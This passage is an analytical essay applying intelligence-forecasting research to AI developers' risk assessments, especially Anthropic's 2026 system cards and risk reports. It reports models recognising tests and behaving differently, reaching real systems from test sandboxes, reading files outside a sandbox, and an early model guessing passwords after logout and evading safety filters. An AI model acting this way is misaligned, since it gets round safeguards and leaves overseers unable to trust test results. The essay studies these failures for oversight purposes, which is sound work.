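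Intelligence analysts seldom learn how their forecasts turned out. One exception was a Canadian unit that wrote strategic assessments, mainly about the Middle East. According to Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, its analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts. The numbers did not appear in the reports sent to readers, but they reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean. Alan Barnes, who worked with the unit, tracked the outcomes, and he and David Mandel then scored the forecasts.

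*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined more than 1,500 forecasts from about six years and found that the analysts were good at telling events that would happen from those that would not, and that their probabilities were well calibrated. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts and scored the 2,013 that could be converted into probabilities. Calibration was again very good, but the analysts were underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than their words implied.

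If the outcomes that a unit calls 75% likely happen 90% of the time, its manager can change future forecasts of 75% to 90%. Mandel and colleagues say such adjustments would remove much of the Canadian analysts' underconfidence. But an agency must first know which way its analysts err. Friedman's advice to treat a judgment of 90% as closer to 60% would help the officials he surveyed but make the Canadian unit's forecasts worse.

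The two groups may differ because they worked under different conditions. Friedman's officials answered dozens of survey questions quickly, and nobody held them responsible for the results. The Canadian analysts wrote reports for senior readers who might blame them for a confident mistake, and Kelly and Mandel note that underconfidence was greatest where such pressure was likely to be strong. Writing "likely" when the evidence justifies "almost certain" helps protect an analyst from blame but makes the report less useful. American forecasts show no single pattern. Friedman cites an analysis of 99 forecasts that found overconfidence in some areas and underconfidence in others. He also cites an analysis of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation, which were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

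The research cannot show that scoring caused the Canadian unit's accuracy, because there was no comparable unit without scoring. The analysts may also have chosen relatively easy questions, and about 44% of the forecasts in the larger study could not be scored.

The form of feedback also matters. Kelly and Mandel distinguish between telling people the correct answers and showing them how their confidence compared with their results. The evidence favours showing the comparison, because people who see only the answers may overcorrect or decide that they knew them all along. However, Martin and Mandel (2025) found that one version of this feedback, based on the practical scoring rule, did not improve the calibration of confidence.

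Prediction markets combine feedback with averaging. American agencies set up a classified one in which analysts could forecast events and see the group's current estimate. Stastny and Lehner found in 2018 that its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from conventional analysis on the same questions. Mandel (2019) supports averaging but was sceptical of both the size of the advantage and the claim that averaging had produced it.

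### Objections to keeping score

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, observed that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. A paper from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, lists some of the reasons analysts give. One is that a single outcome can't show whether a probability was right, because an event with a 70% chance will fail to happen 30% of the time. But a large group of forecasts can be checked together. If about 70 of 100 such events happen, the forecasts were well calibrated.

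Other analysts say that accuracy is the wrong standard, since policymakers want understanding and options. Some warn that scoring accuracy would discourage early warnings, because analysts would wait until they were confident, and by then it would be too late for anyone to prepare. Scoring need not have that effect if analysts attach honest probabilities to their warnings. An analyst who says there is a 15% chance of an attack gives the government something to act on, and will score well if attacks follow about 15% of such warnings.

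A more serious problem is that a good warning can prevent the event it predicts. If an analyst forecasts an invasion and the government deters it by moving troops, the forecast will look wrong. The National Research Council lists this among the obstacles to learning from intelligence work. An agency can reduce the problem by asking for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an invasion if the government does nothing, but it can score them only when the condition is met.

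### Adding forecasts to the techniques

In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a RAND paper from May 2026, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro propose that agencies add forecasting to their existing techniques, not replace them. Analysts would combine probabilistic reasoning and carefully designed questions with methods such as scenario planning and red-team analysis. Agencies may accept this more easily than a replacement for established practice.

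The proposal could fix some specific weaknesses. For example, an office might write four scenarios for a country's future without saying how likely each one is. It could give each scenario a probability and check that the four, plus any chance that none of them happens, add up to 100%. It could then turn each scenario's warning signs into questions with dates, such as "Will the central bank restrict withdrawals before 1 March?", and have three analysts answer separately. After those dates, it would know how well the analysts had done and whether the signs were specific enough to detect. RAND's earlier review of finished intelligence found that some warning signs were not.

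Averaging and structured techniques may not both help when combined. In the experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, averaging worked better on judgments made before ACH. An agency that wants the benefit of averaging might therefore do better to collect probabilities first, then use a technique to explain or challenge them.

Researchers have also begun to test language models as an aid to forecasters. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant available. One assistant had instructions to reason like an excellent forecaster, and a second had instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. People with either assistant were 24 to 28% more accurate than a comparison group using a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Because the second assistant was meant to give poor advice, its success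 suggests that much of the benefit came from something other than sound forecasting advice, perhaps the extra information or the prompt to think again. The participants were not analysts, and the study used only six questions, one of which had an unusually large influence on the results.

### Questions that take years to answer

Most of these improvements were measured on questions that resolve soon, because tournament organisers can only score questions with a clear answer and an early deadline. Intelligence agencies also have to judge things that may stay hidden, such as whether a government has a secret weapons programme. The United States learned the true state of Iraq's weapons programmes only after invading and searching the country.

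Practice on checkable questions might also improve judgment on questions that can't be checked. The officials Friedman studied were overconfident in words as well as numbers, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. They were overconfident about both current facts and future events, which suggests that agencies can use quick factual quizzes to detect biases that also affect slower judgments. But the quizzes may not train people to correct those biases in every kind of judgment. In Kelly and Mandel's study, improvement did not carry over from one kind of question to another, even though both were about the populations of cities.

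Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to learn from. If the true chance of an attack is 1% and an analyst says 3%, the error adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. Saying 60% when the true chance is 80% adds 0.04, a hundred times as much. An agency would need several hundred similar cases to tell whether the analyst who says 1% is more accurate than the one who says 3%, and it will seldom have that many. Analysts can therefore learn a good deal from their scores on events that happen often, but much less about the surprise attacks that agencies most want to foresee.

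## How do AI developers judge risk, and what would the techniques add?

Companies that build advanced AI systems also have to judge the risk of disasters that have never happened, so they can learn little from comparing their ratings with outcomes. Documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 describe parts of their methods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its procedure step by step.

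### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing its tests of that model. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report on all its released models and some that only its staff use. There it rates the overall risk and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

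Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create.

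The policy requires a full outside review only if a model can automate AI research to a set degree and the public report omits information that an outside researcher would need. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let the Trust ask for a review at any time. The Trust did not ask for one for the August risk report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

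Outsiders have reviewed other documents. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as did two of the writers' colleagues. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers one part of the risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. Its reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages omitted from the public report, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. For an update in April, Anthropic also gave the omitted passages to its internal Stress-Testing Team. METR resembles Nemeth's sincere dissenter more than an assigned devil's advocate, because its staff can publish what they think, although they depend on the company for access.

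Anthropic plans to pay an outside party to check, about once a year, whether it followed its own policy. The check will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", much as the American agencies' quality reviews did.

Anthropic's rules for drafting, reviewing and approving a risk report do not mention a key-assumptions check, ACH or a pre-mortem. Neither does the description of its risk assessment in the July system card for its Opus 5 model. Staff may use one of these techniques informally, and other developers may use them without disclosing it.

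OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, models used only inside the company, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

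### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) rates the model's alignment risk as "very low". Alignment risk here means the risk that a model's misaligned actions, which go against its makers' intentions, contribute substantially to significant harm. The rating depends largely on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall, and its behaviour in tests raised no new concerns. If Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it was probably wrong about Opus 5 too.

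*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the same step in an earlier card. It claims only that Anthropic's reassurance went further than its evidence in some places, not that the model was unsafe.

Three weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic gave the same rating in its 1 September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. In that card, it attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after it and others disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

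The August report resembles a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to older safety-critical industries. Anthropic can't yet specify which tests would show that a model is safe, so its policy asks for a "strong argument" that it is. The company concedes that developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly.

Mowshowitz describes how the argument works. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. One is already known, one is unknown and would appear in a broad range of situations ("pervasive"), and one is unknown and would appear only in particular circumstances ("context-dependent"). For each kind,

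risk = probability that it exists × catastrophic harm expected if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop.

The risk from misalignment is the sum of the three results. Anthropic supports its estimate with eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as hiding their plans from the written reasoning that staff and software monitor. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have misjudged those abilities, and that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. MacEachin would have called the claim a linchpin. A key-assumptions check could add little here, because Anthropic already lists this claim first.

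The formula needs numbers, but the claims are mostly in words. Anthropic calls pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and says that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm. Under ODNI's definitions, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20% and "likely" means 55 to 80%, which leaves a 20 to 45% chance that the safeguards fail. An analyst using those definitions would put the remaining risk at between 1% (5% × 20%) and 9% (20% × 45%) of the harm a pervasively misaligned model could be expected to cause. Few people would call the higher figure low if that harm were catastrophic. Anthropic presumably means much smaller figures, but Mowshowitz thinks that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because of the uncertainty. Mowshowitz read the same arguments and leaned towards "medium".

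Anthropic is more exact about one danger, that someone designs a new biological weapon. By Mowshowitz's account, it puts the chance that a given group tries at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and the chance that a successful weapon is used within a decade at 5 to 20%. Multiplied together, these give a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group. The overall estimates he reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times higher, as they would be if there were about ten such groups. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, but giving separate estimates lets critics dispute a specific one. Mowshowitz thinks the estimated chance of use is far too low.

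### Staff impressions and model judges

Some of the most important risk ratings come from staff opinion. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has doubled the pace of AI progress. The company used to show that a model was below the threshold by giving it automated research tasks that it failed. Opus 5 beat the top human performance level on all but two of these tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them. The most significant factor in its July judgment was that staff had used Opus 5 extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones.

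People who do a job every day are well placed to notice what a model can't do, but Anthropic does not say in that part of the card how many people it asked or how much they agreed. An agency following the research on forecasting would have several engineers separately write down the probability that the model could complete specified projects, then average their answers and check them later.

The August report includes a firmer measure, CoBench, which measures the share of difficult technical problems already solved by Anthropic's staff that a model can diagnose. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. That figure is itself a judgment, but because Anthropic stated it in advance, the company will find it harder to explain away the result if a later model reaches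 it.

Other ratings depend on very few cases. In automated biology tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. But Anthropic judged it less capable of helping to create new weapons, partly because of a small experiment in which models ran a 24-hour protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 requested designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another. Anthropic says it has not run such experiments at scale. According to Mowshowitz, the August report based its estimate of how much AI was speeding up robotics research on an interview with one person, who said 10%.

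Anthropic also uses its own models as judges. The LessWrong post objects that the models judging Opus 4.8's alignment were very similar to it. If they share a blind spot with it, adding more judges of the same kind won't help.

Claude also reviews the assessments. Its review of the August report raised a concern, which Mowshowitz shares, that a company may shape its models to do well on the measures it knows it will use. A model can therefore usefully criticize its maker's argument. But Anthropic warns in its policy that as AI systems do more of the research behind risk assessments, much of the key evidence could become suspect because the systems might manipulate it.

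### Checking that a test environment is isolated

Developers test dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the test safe by isolating it from real systems. In 2026 that isolation failed at both Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models reached real outside systems during security tests.

Suppose a team had run a key-assumptions check beforehand, using the questions from the CIA paper that Artner and colleagues describe. The entries below are invented.

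| Question about "the test environment is isolated" | Possible entry before the test |
|---|---|
| What supports it? | The settings block outside connections, and earlier tests raised no alarm |
| What counts against it? | People change settings, and newer models are better at finding gaps |
| Could it have been true once but not now? | Yes, if older models were too weak to find a gap |
| What follows if it is wrong? | A model could damage a real organisation |
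| Who disagrees? | Nobody on the team |
| Rating | Supported |

The exercise is useful because the second and third entries give the team reasons to look again. But the team could complete every line without discovering that a connection was open. The absence of an alarm is weak support if nobody has checked whether an escape would trigger one. After the incidents, the office of US congressman Greg Casar sent Anthropic a letter with a version of the fifth question, asking whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk.

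Suppose that 5% of test environments have a leak, and that a team that trusts its engineers marks "supported" for 98% of the sealed environments and 90% of the leaking ones. The rating would then reduce the chance of a leak only from 5% to 4.6%. If an engineer inside the environment instead tried to contact an outside server, and the attempt always failed in a sealed environment but failed only 5% of the time in a leaking one, a failed attempt would reduce the chance of a leak from 5% to about 0.3%.

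Developers can test their assumptions more easily than intelligence analysts can. American analysts could not enter Iraq to check their assumptions about its weapons, but engineers can try a connection before each test. The best use of a key-assumptions check for developers is therefore to produce a list of things to test, with a name and a date beside each one. Marking an assumption "supported" without testing it leaves out the most important step.

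The connection test has limits too. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated a low-severity incident. If a simple connection test missed half of all leaks, a clean result would lower the chance of a leak only from 5% to 2.6%. A skilled attacker, or a model told to get out, would test the sandbox better. Mowshowitz recommends assuming that the model can escape, and says Anthropic mostly does so already. In that case, the team concentrates on the fourth question and limits the damage an escape could do.

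A check also can't help with an assumption that nobody writes down. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that these filters did not run on conversations with outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz explains that this traffic was labelled "internal use". He also reports that Anthropic retroactively raised a February risk rating from "very low" to "low". Staff who knew the company had built the filters would have had little reason to ask whether they were on.

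A pre-mortem might bring out more of these hidden assumptions. It is easier to write "the filter was never running" once the leader has announced that the filter failed. A pre-mortem could also add to Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping the company's control. Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. Mowshowitz disagrees, partly because the company leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code, whereas much of the harm in OpenAI's incidents was incidental to what the models were trying to do. People who had just imagined a failure in detail would probably have included carelessness. No study has tested whether pre-mortems help AI developers in this way.

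### A model that behaved well in testing

ACH is more useful for a different kind of question. Suppose a model has passed a safety test, meaning that it had an opportunity to do something harmful and didn't take it. At least three hypotheses could explain the result:

- **Safe:** the model could do harm, but it behaves well whether or not anyone is testing it.
- **Test-aware:** the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.
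- **Incapable:** the model lacks the ability to do the harm.

The test-aware hypothesis is plausible. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use even when its output did not mention the difference, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic also found elevated test awareness in Opus 5, though less than in some other recent models.

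The table applies Bayes' rule with illustrative figures. Even a safe model sometimes fails, perhaps because it misunderstands the task.

| | Safe | Test-aware | Incapable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of passing if the hypothesis is true | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| First row × second row | 76% | 9% | 9.5% |
| Probability after a pass | 80.4% | 9.5% | 10.1% |
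| Probability after a failure | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |

Dividing the products by their sum, 94.5%, gives the probabilities after a pass. The probability that the model is test-aware falls only from 10% to about 9.5%. The pass is weak evidence because a test-aware model would pass almost as often as a safe one. A failure would be more informative because it would almost double the probability that the model is test-aware.

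An assessor using ACH would probably notice this, since rating evidence is the part of the work that ACH improved in the British trial. The assessor would rate the pass "consistent" with every hypothesis, so Heuer's fourth step would remove its row. But with no minuses in any column, all three hypotheses would then tie in the scoring, even though the assessor initially thought one was eight times as probable as either of the others.

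Each additional test of the same kind reduces the risk only slightly. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is test-aware by 90/95, so it would take about 45 passes to lower the probability from 10% to 1%, even if the results were independent. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise a similar one, so 45 similar tests may provide little more evidence than one.

Better-disguised tests help much faster. The 90% pass rate could come from a model that recognises and passes eight tests in ten, but passes only half of the others. Passing one test it could not recognise would lower the probability that the model is test-aware in this way from 10% to 5.5%, and passing five independent ones would lower it to about 0.4%. Anthropic tries something like this by building tests from its own code and from records of real sessions. It concluded that awareness of tests was unlikely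 to have significantly undermined its assessment of Opus 5.

Evidence from real use adds another row to the matrix. In fewer than 0.01% of the Opus 5 responses that Anthropic monitored internally, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain improper access to a service. In one case, an early version tried to get back into a service by guessing common passwords after being logged out. Anthropic thinks the model was only trying to finish its tasks and doesn't regard such actions as a significant risk. An assessor using the matrix would also have to ask how often a test-aware model would do the same thing, and whether it would behave as well if it knew that nobody was monitoring it.

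Neither ordinary nor disguised safety tests distinguish a safe model from an incapable one. To tell them apart, a developer has to ask the model to show what it can do. Anthropic does this in some areas with a version of the model that has had its safeguards removed. As models improve, it becomes harder to argue that they are incapable, as happened when Opus 5 passed most of the automated research tasks. A developer that has relied on that argument then needs stronger evidence that the model is safe.

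The starting probabilities affect the conclusion more than passing the test does. Someone who started with a 50% probability that the model was test-aware, 40% that it was safe and 10% that it was incapable would still think it about 49% likely to be test-aware after a pass. Two people who disagree about a model will therefore still disagree after it passes an ordinary test. To make progress, they would have to discuss their starting probabilities, which a rating of "low" does not include.

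## Would the techniques counter AI developers' optimism or become a ritual?

The people who supply those starting probabilities usually work for the company that built the model. If they are too optimistic, the answer will be too, whether they use Bayes' rule, a matrix or a list of assumptions. Establishing whether they are too optimistic is harder than it sounds.

### How optimistic are developers?

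Surveys offer weak evidence that AI developers are optimistic. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American experts. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Optimism in industry could explain this gap, but company staff may also know more about the precautions, and people who distrust companies tend not to work for them. The question measured trust rather than estimates of the probability of a disaster, and "private companies" covers far more than the few firms that build the most advanced models.

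Changes in a company's own ratings are more direct evidence. Anthropic rates four kinds of danger in its risk reports. In August 2026 it raised two of the ratings, neither above "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An unbiased assessor should revise ratings down about as often as up, so two increases could suggest that the earlier ratings were too optimistic. But two revisions would both be upward by chance a quarter of the time, and both increases followed new information: the cybersecurity incidents and the discovery that some filters had not been running.

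Outside reviewers have found weak arguments behind ratings they accepted. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February assessment of the risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low", partly because of a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey's sample was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the rating because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do research in key fields.

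The August report has the best example of a public claim that was more reassuring than the private one. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the thresholds in its policy. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called it more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also concluded that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

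Many staff, however, are alarmed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a stream of warnings from industry employees who fear that the newest models are becoming too powerful to control. On the speed of research, insiders seem to have been closer to the later evidence than outsiders were. METR's final estimate, in November, was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast still believable. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

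One explanation that fits all of this is that the optimism may lie less in what staff believe than in what the company publishes, after several people have edited a draft and someone has chosen between "less than two" and "roughly two". If so, a technique that helps individual engineers think of alternatives would add little, and it would be more useful to record what each of them thought before the drafting began.

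Developers who share outsiders' fears are not necessarily accurate either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, who had excellent records on shorter-range questions, was 0.38%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap, and nobody can yet check which group was more accurate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that influential forecasts of imminent superintelligence are too high. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

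Enthusiasm for AI can also make a risk estimate too high. METR timed 16 experienced open-source programmers in 2025. They expected AI tools to make them 24% faster and believed afterwards that they had been 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when using the tools. Staff who overrate their tools in this way would overestimate how much AI is speeding up research, which would make a company look closer to a dangerous threshold than it is.

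In these examples, a few public claims went further than the evidence for them, mostly at Anthropic. The company looks worse partly because it publishes enough for critics to check. It is still unknown whether developers underestimate the chance of catastrophe.

### Who fills in the cells

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, separated the biases that analysts can correct with logic, or by breaking a question into parts, from those that are hard to correct. They put the desire for a particular outcome or option in the second group. Such biases can be unconscious, and can come from social pressure or an organisation's circumstances as well as from self-interest. Their suggested remedies include consulting several experts with different points of view, asking people to bet against the outcome they want, and using scoring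 rules, which reward people for honest probabilities once the outcome is known.

A developer's optimism could begin with who takes the job. People who think that nobody can build advanced AI safely will seldom apply to build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recalls asking himself years ago whether to work in the field at all, and deciding that the risks depended heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He adds that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. Such recruits probably worry about AI more than most engineers do, but they also tend to think a careful company can manage the danger.

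A company's risk estimates can be lower because of who joins it, without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 100 qualified researchers disagree about the chance of a disaster, with half saying 2% and half 20%. Their average is 11%. If 40 of those who say 2% and 10 of those who say 20% take jobs at the company, its staff average is 5.6%. A manager who averages every employee's estimate, as the forecasting research recommends, will still get 5.6%.

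Developers also have a financial motive for optimism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. This motive can matter even if nobody lies, because a manager has to justify another month of tests much more than an on-time release. But it doesn't always decide the outcome. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

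Staff also come to share beliefs by working together. If ten colleagues who have read the same documents all mark an assumption "supported", their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion. The closest test of whether a technique can counter an employer's influence is the German expert-witness experiment, in which the ACH matrix did not reduce the influence of the side that hired the expert.

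### Answering for the method or for the result

Making people justify their judgments is a common remedy, but it works only in some conditions. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that people think more self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose view they don't know. The audience also has to care about accuracy and about how people reached their opinions. If people know what the audience wants, they drift towards it, and if they have already committed themselves to a position, they look for ways to defend it.

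A company fails on both counts if it fills in a key-assumptions check the week before a release, because by then the team has built the model and everybody knows which answer lets the release go ahead.

According to the same review, holding people responsible for outcomes can make them defensive. But in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found that it can also improve forecasts. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. All three accountable groups did better than the group that answered for neither. Those who answered for accuracy beat those who answered for reasoning, and their lead grew over time. However, those who answered for reasoning shared knowledge that helped other people's forecasts.

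An annual check on whether Anthropic followed its own policy is accountability for process. The tournament suggests that such a check is worth having but omits the more useful part, accountability for outcomes. The forecasters could be held to outcomes because their questions resolved within months, but a developer would need substitute outcomes because the disasters at issue may never happen.

### The Nimrod safety case

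Britain's armed forces have already seen a structured safety argument become a ritual. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Fuel had probably escaped and reached an exposed section of a duct carrying very hot air.

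The safety case should have identified this danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, worked on it between 2001 and 2005 with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft and QinetiQ, a defence company that served as independent adviser. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many remained. QinetiQ agreed to the sign-off without having read the reports properly. The Ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated the fire risk from the duct "tolerable".

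Haddon-Cave found incompetence and some cynicism, but he thought a shared assumption had undermined the whole exercise. Nearly everyone involved believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who wrote the document therefore treated it as paperwork, when its purpose was to find out whether that belief was true. Part of the 30-year record was also out of date, because the RAF had fitted the refuelling equipment in 1982 and the earlier flights were no evidence about fuel escaping during refuelling. It would have been good to ask the CIA paper's question of whether an assumption used to be true but no longer is.

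AI developers have much shorter records, and they replace their models every few months. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with an earlier model is a reasonable argument only if someone has independently tested the earlier model's rating.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to discourage authors from starting with the conclusion. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and produced by the people who ran the equipment. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages. A report that long isn't necessarily a ritual, but few people outside the company will check its argument.

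One crash cannot show how often safety cases fail, and Haddon-Cave examined the Nimrod's because the aircraft had been lost. The safety case is still relevant to AI because the people who prepared it had an outside adviser, a formal procedure and a list of hazards that included the one that probably killed the crew.

### Correcting estimates from past results

Planners of large public projects have a different remedy for optimism, one that works even if they don't notice it. Consultants at Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large British projects in 2002. The Treasury then told departments to raise their early cost estimates by a percentage based on the type of project. The highest recommended increase in capital costs was 24% for ordinary buildings, 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for equipment and development projects.

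In reference-class forecasting, planners compare a project with a group of finished ones and see how far those exceeded their budgets. The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg calculated the figures for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004. A rail project needed 40% more than its estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% more to have an 80% chance. A line estimated at £100 million would therefore get a budget of £140 million or £157 million, however confident the engineers were in their plan.

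Later evidence supports reference-class forecasting more than it supports the way governments use it. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested the method on 56 completed projects and found that it forecast cost and duration better than two established methods. Britain's National Audit Office, in *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013), found that over-optimism persisted ten years after the Treasury's guidance, and named poor incentives and weak challenge among the causes. Under that guidance, planners could reduce the percentage added to their estimates once they had shown that they were managing the risks, which gave people who wanted a low figure a way to get one. The method's forecasts can also be too low. The promoters of Edinburgh's tram estimated £320 million, and a reference-class forecast gave £400 million as the figure with an 80% chance of being enough. The city opened a shorter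 line than planned in 2014, at a cost of £776 million.

AI companies have no group of past catastrophes to compare with. Their own ratings are too few to help, since two upward revisions out of four are compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 93%. But they have many smaller failures to count. If engineers certified 60 test environments as sealed and three later turned out to leak, the starting estimate of the chance that the next one leaks is about 5%, however confident its builders are. A company could calculate similar rates for safeguards found switched off, or for models that passed a capability level sooner than staff had predicted. No developer appears to have published such rates.

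### What adoption would gain and cost

The best argument for adopting the techniques is that they would give outsiders specific claims to challenge. METR could find the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had cited the survey, and could calculate 1.97 because the company had recorded the figures. A list of assumptions dated before the release would let outsiders also challenge claims that now go unrecorded, such as "the filters are running on all traffic", and would make it harder for a company to say afterwards that it had always known an assumption was shaky.

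The technique can provide this benefit without improving anyone's judgment, so the disappointing experiments on ACH count little against it. But the benefit depends on an outsider reading the record, and on the record being honest enough to be useful. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that a government could specify a risk report that a company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's law and kept its own policy alongside it.

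The first harm is false assurance. People who watch a team spend two days on a pre-mortem and a matrix will probably trust its conclusion more, though the research does little to justify that trust. The Nimrod's operators would have been better off knowing that nobody had examined the duct than having a document that listed the danger as tolerable.

A careful review may also take so long that it describes a model customers have already stopped using. METR's assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and Anthropic released new models during that period. A quick review avoids this delay but is more likely to repeat what the team already believes.

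Nobody can tell from outcomes whether the procedure is working. If the yearly risk of catastrophe were 1%, a year would probably pass without one whether the procedure was useful or an empty ritual.

### Four conditions

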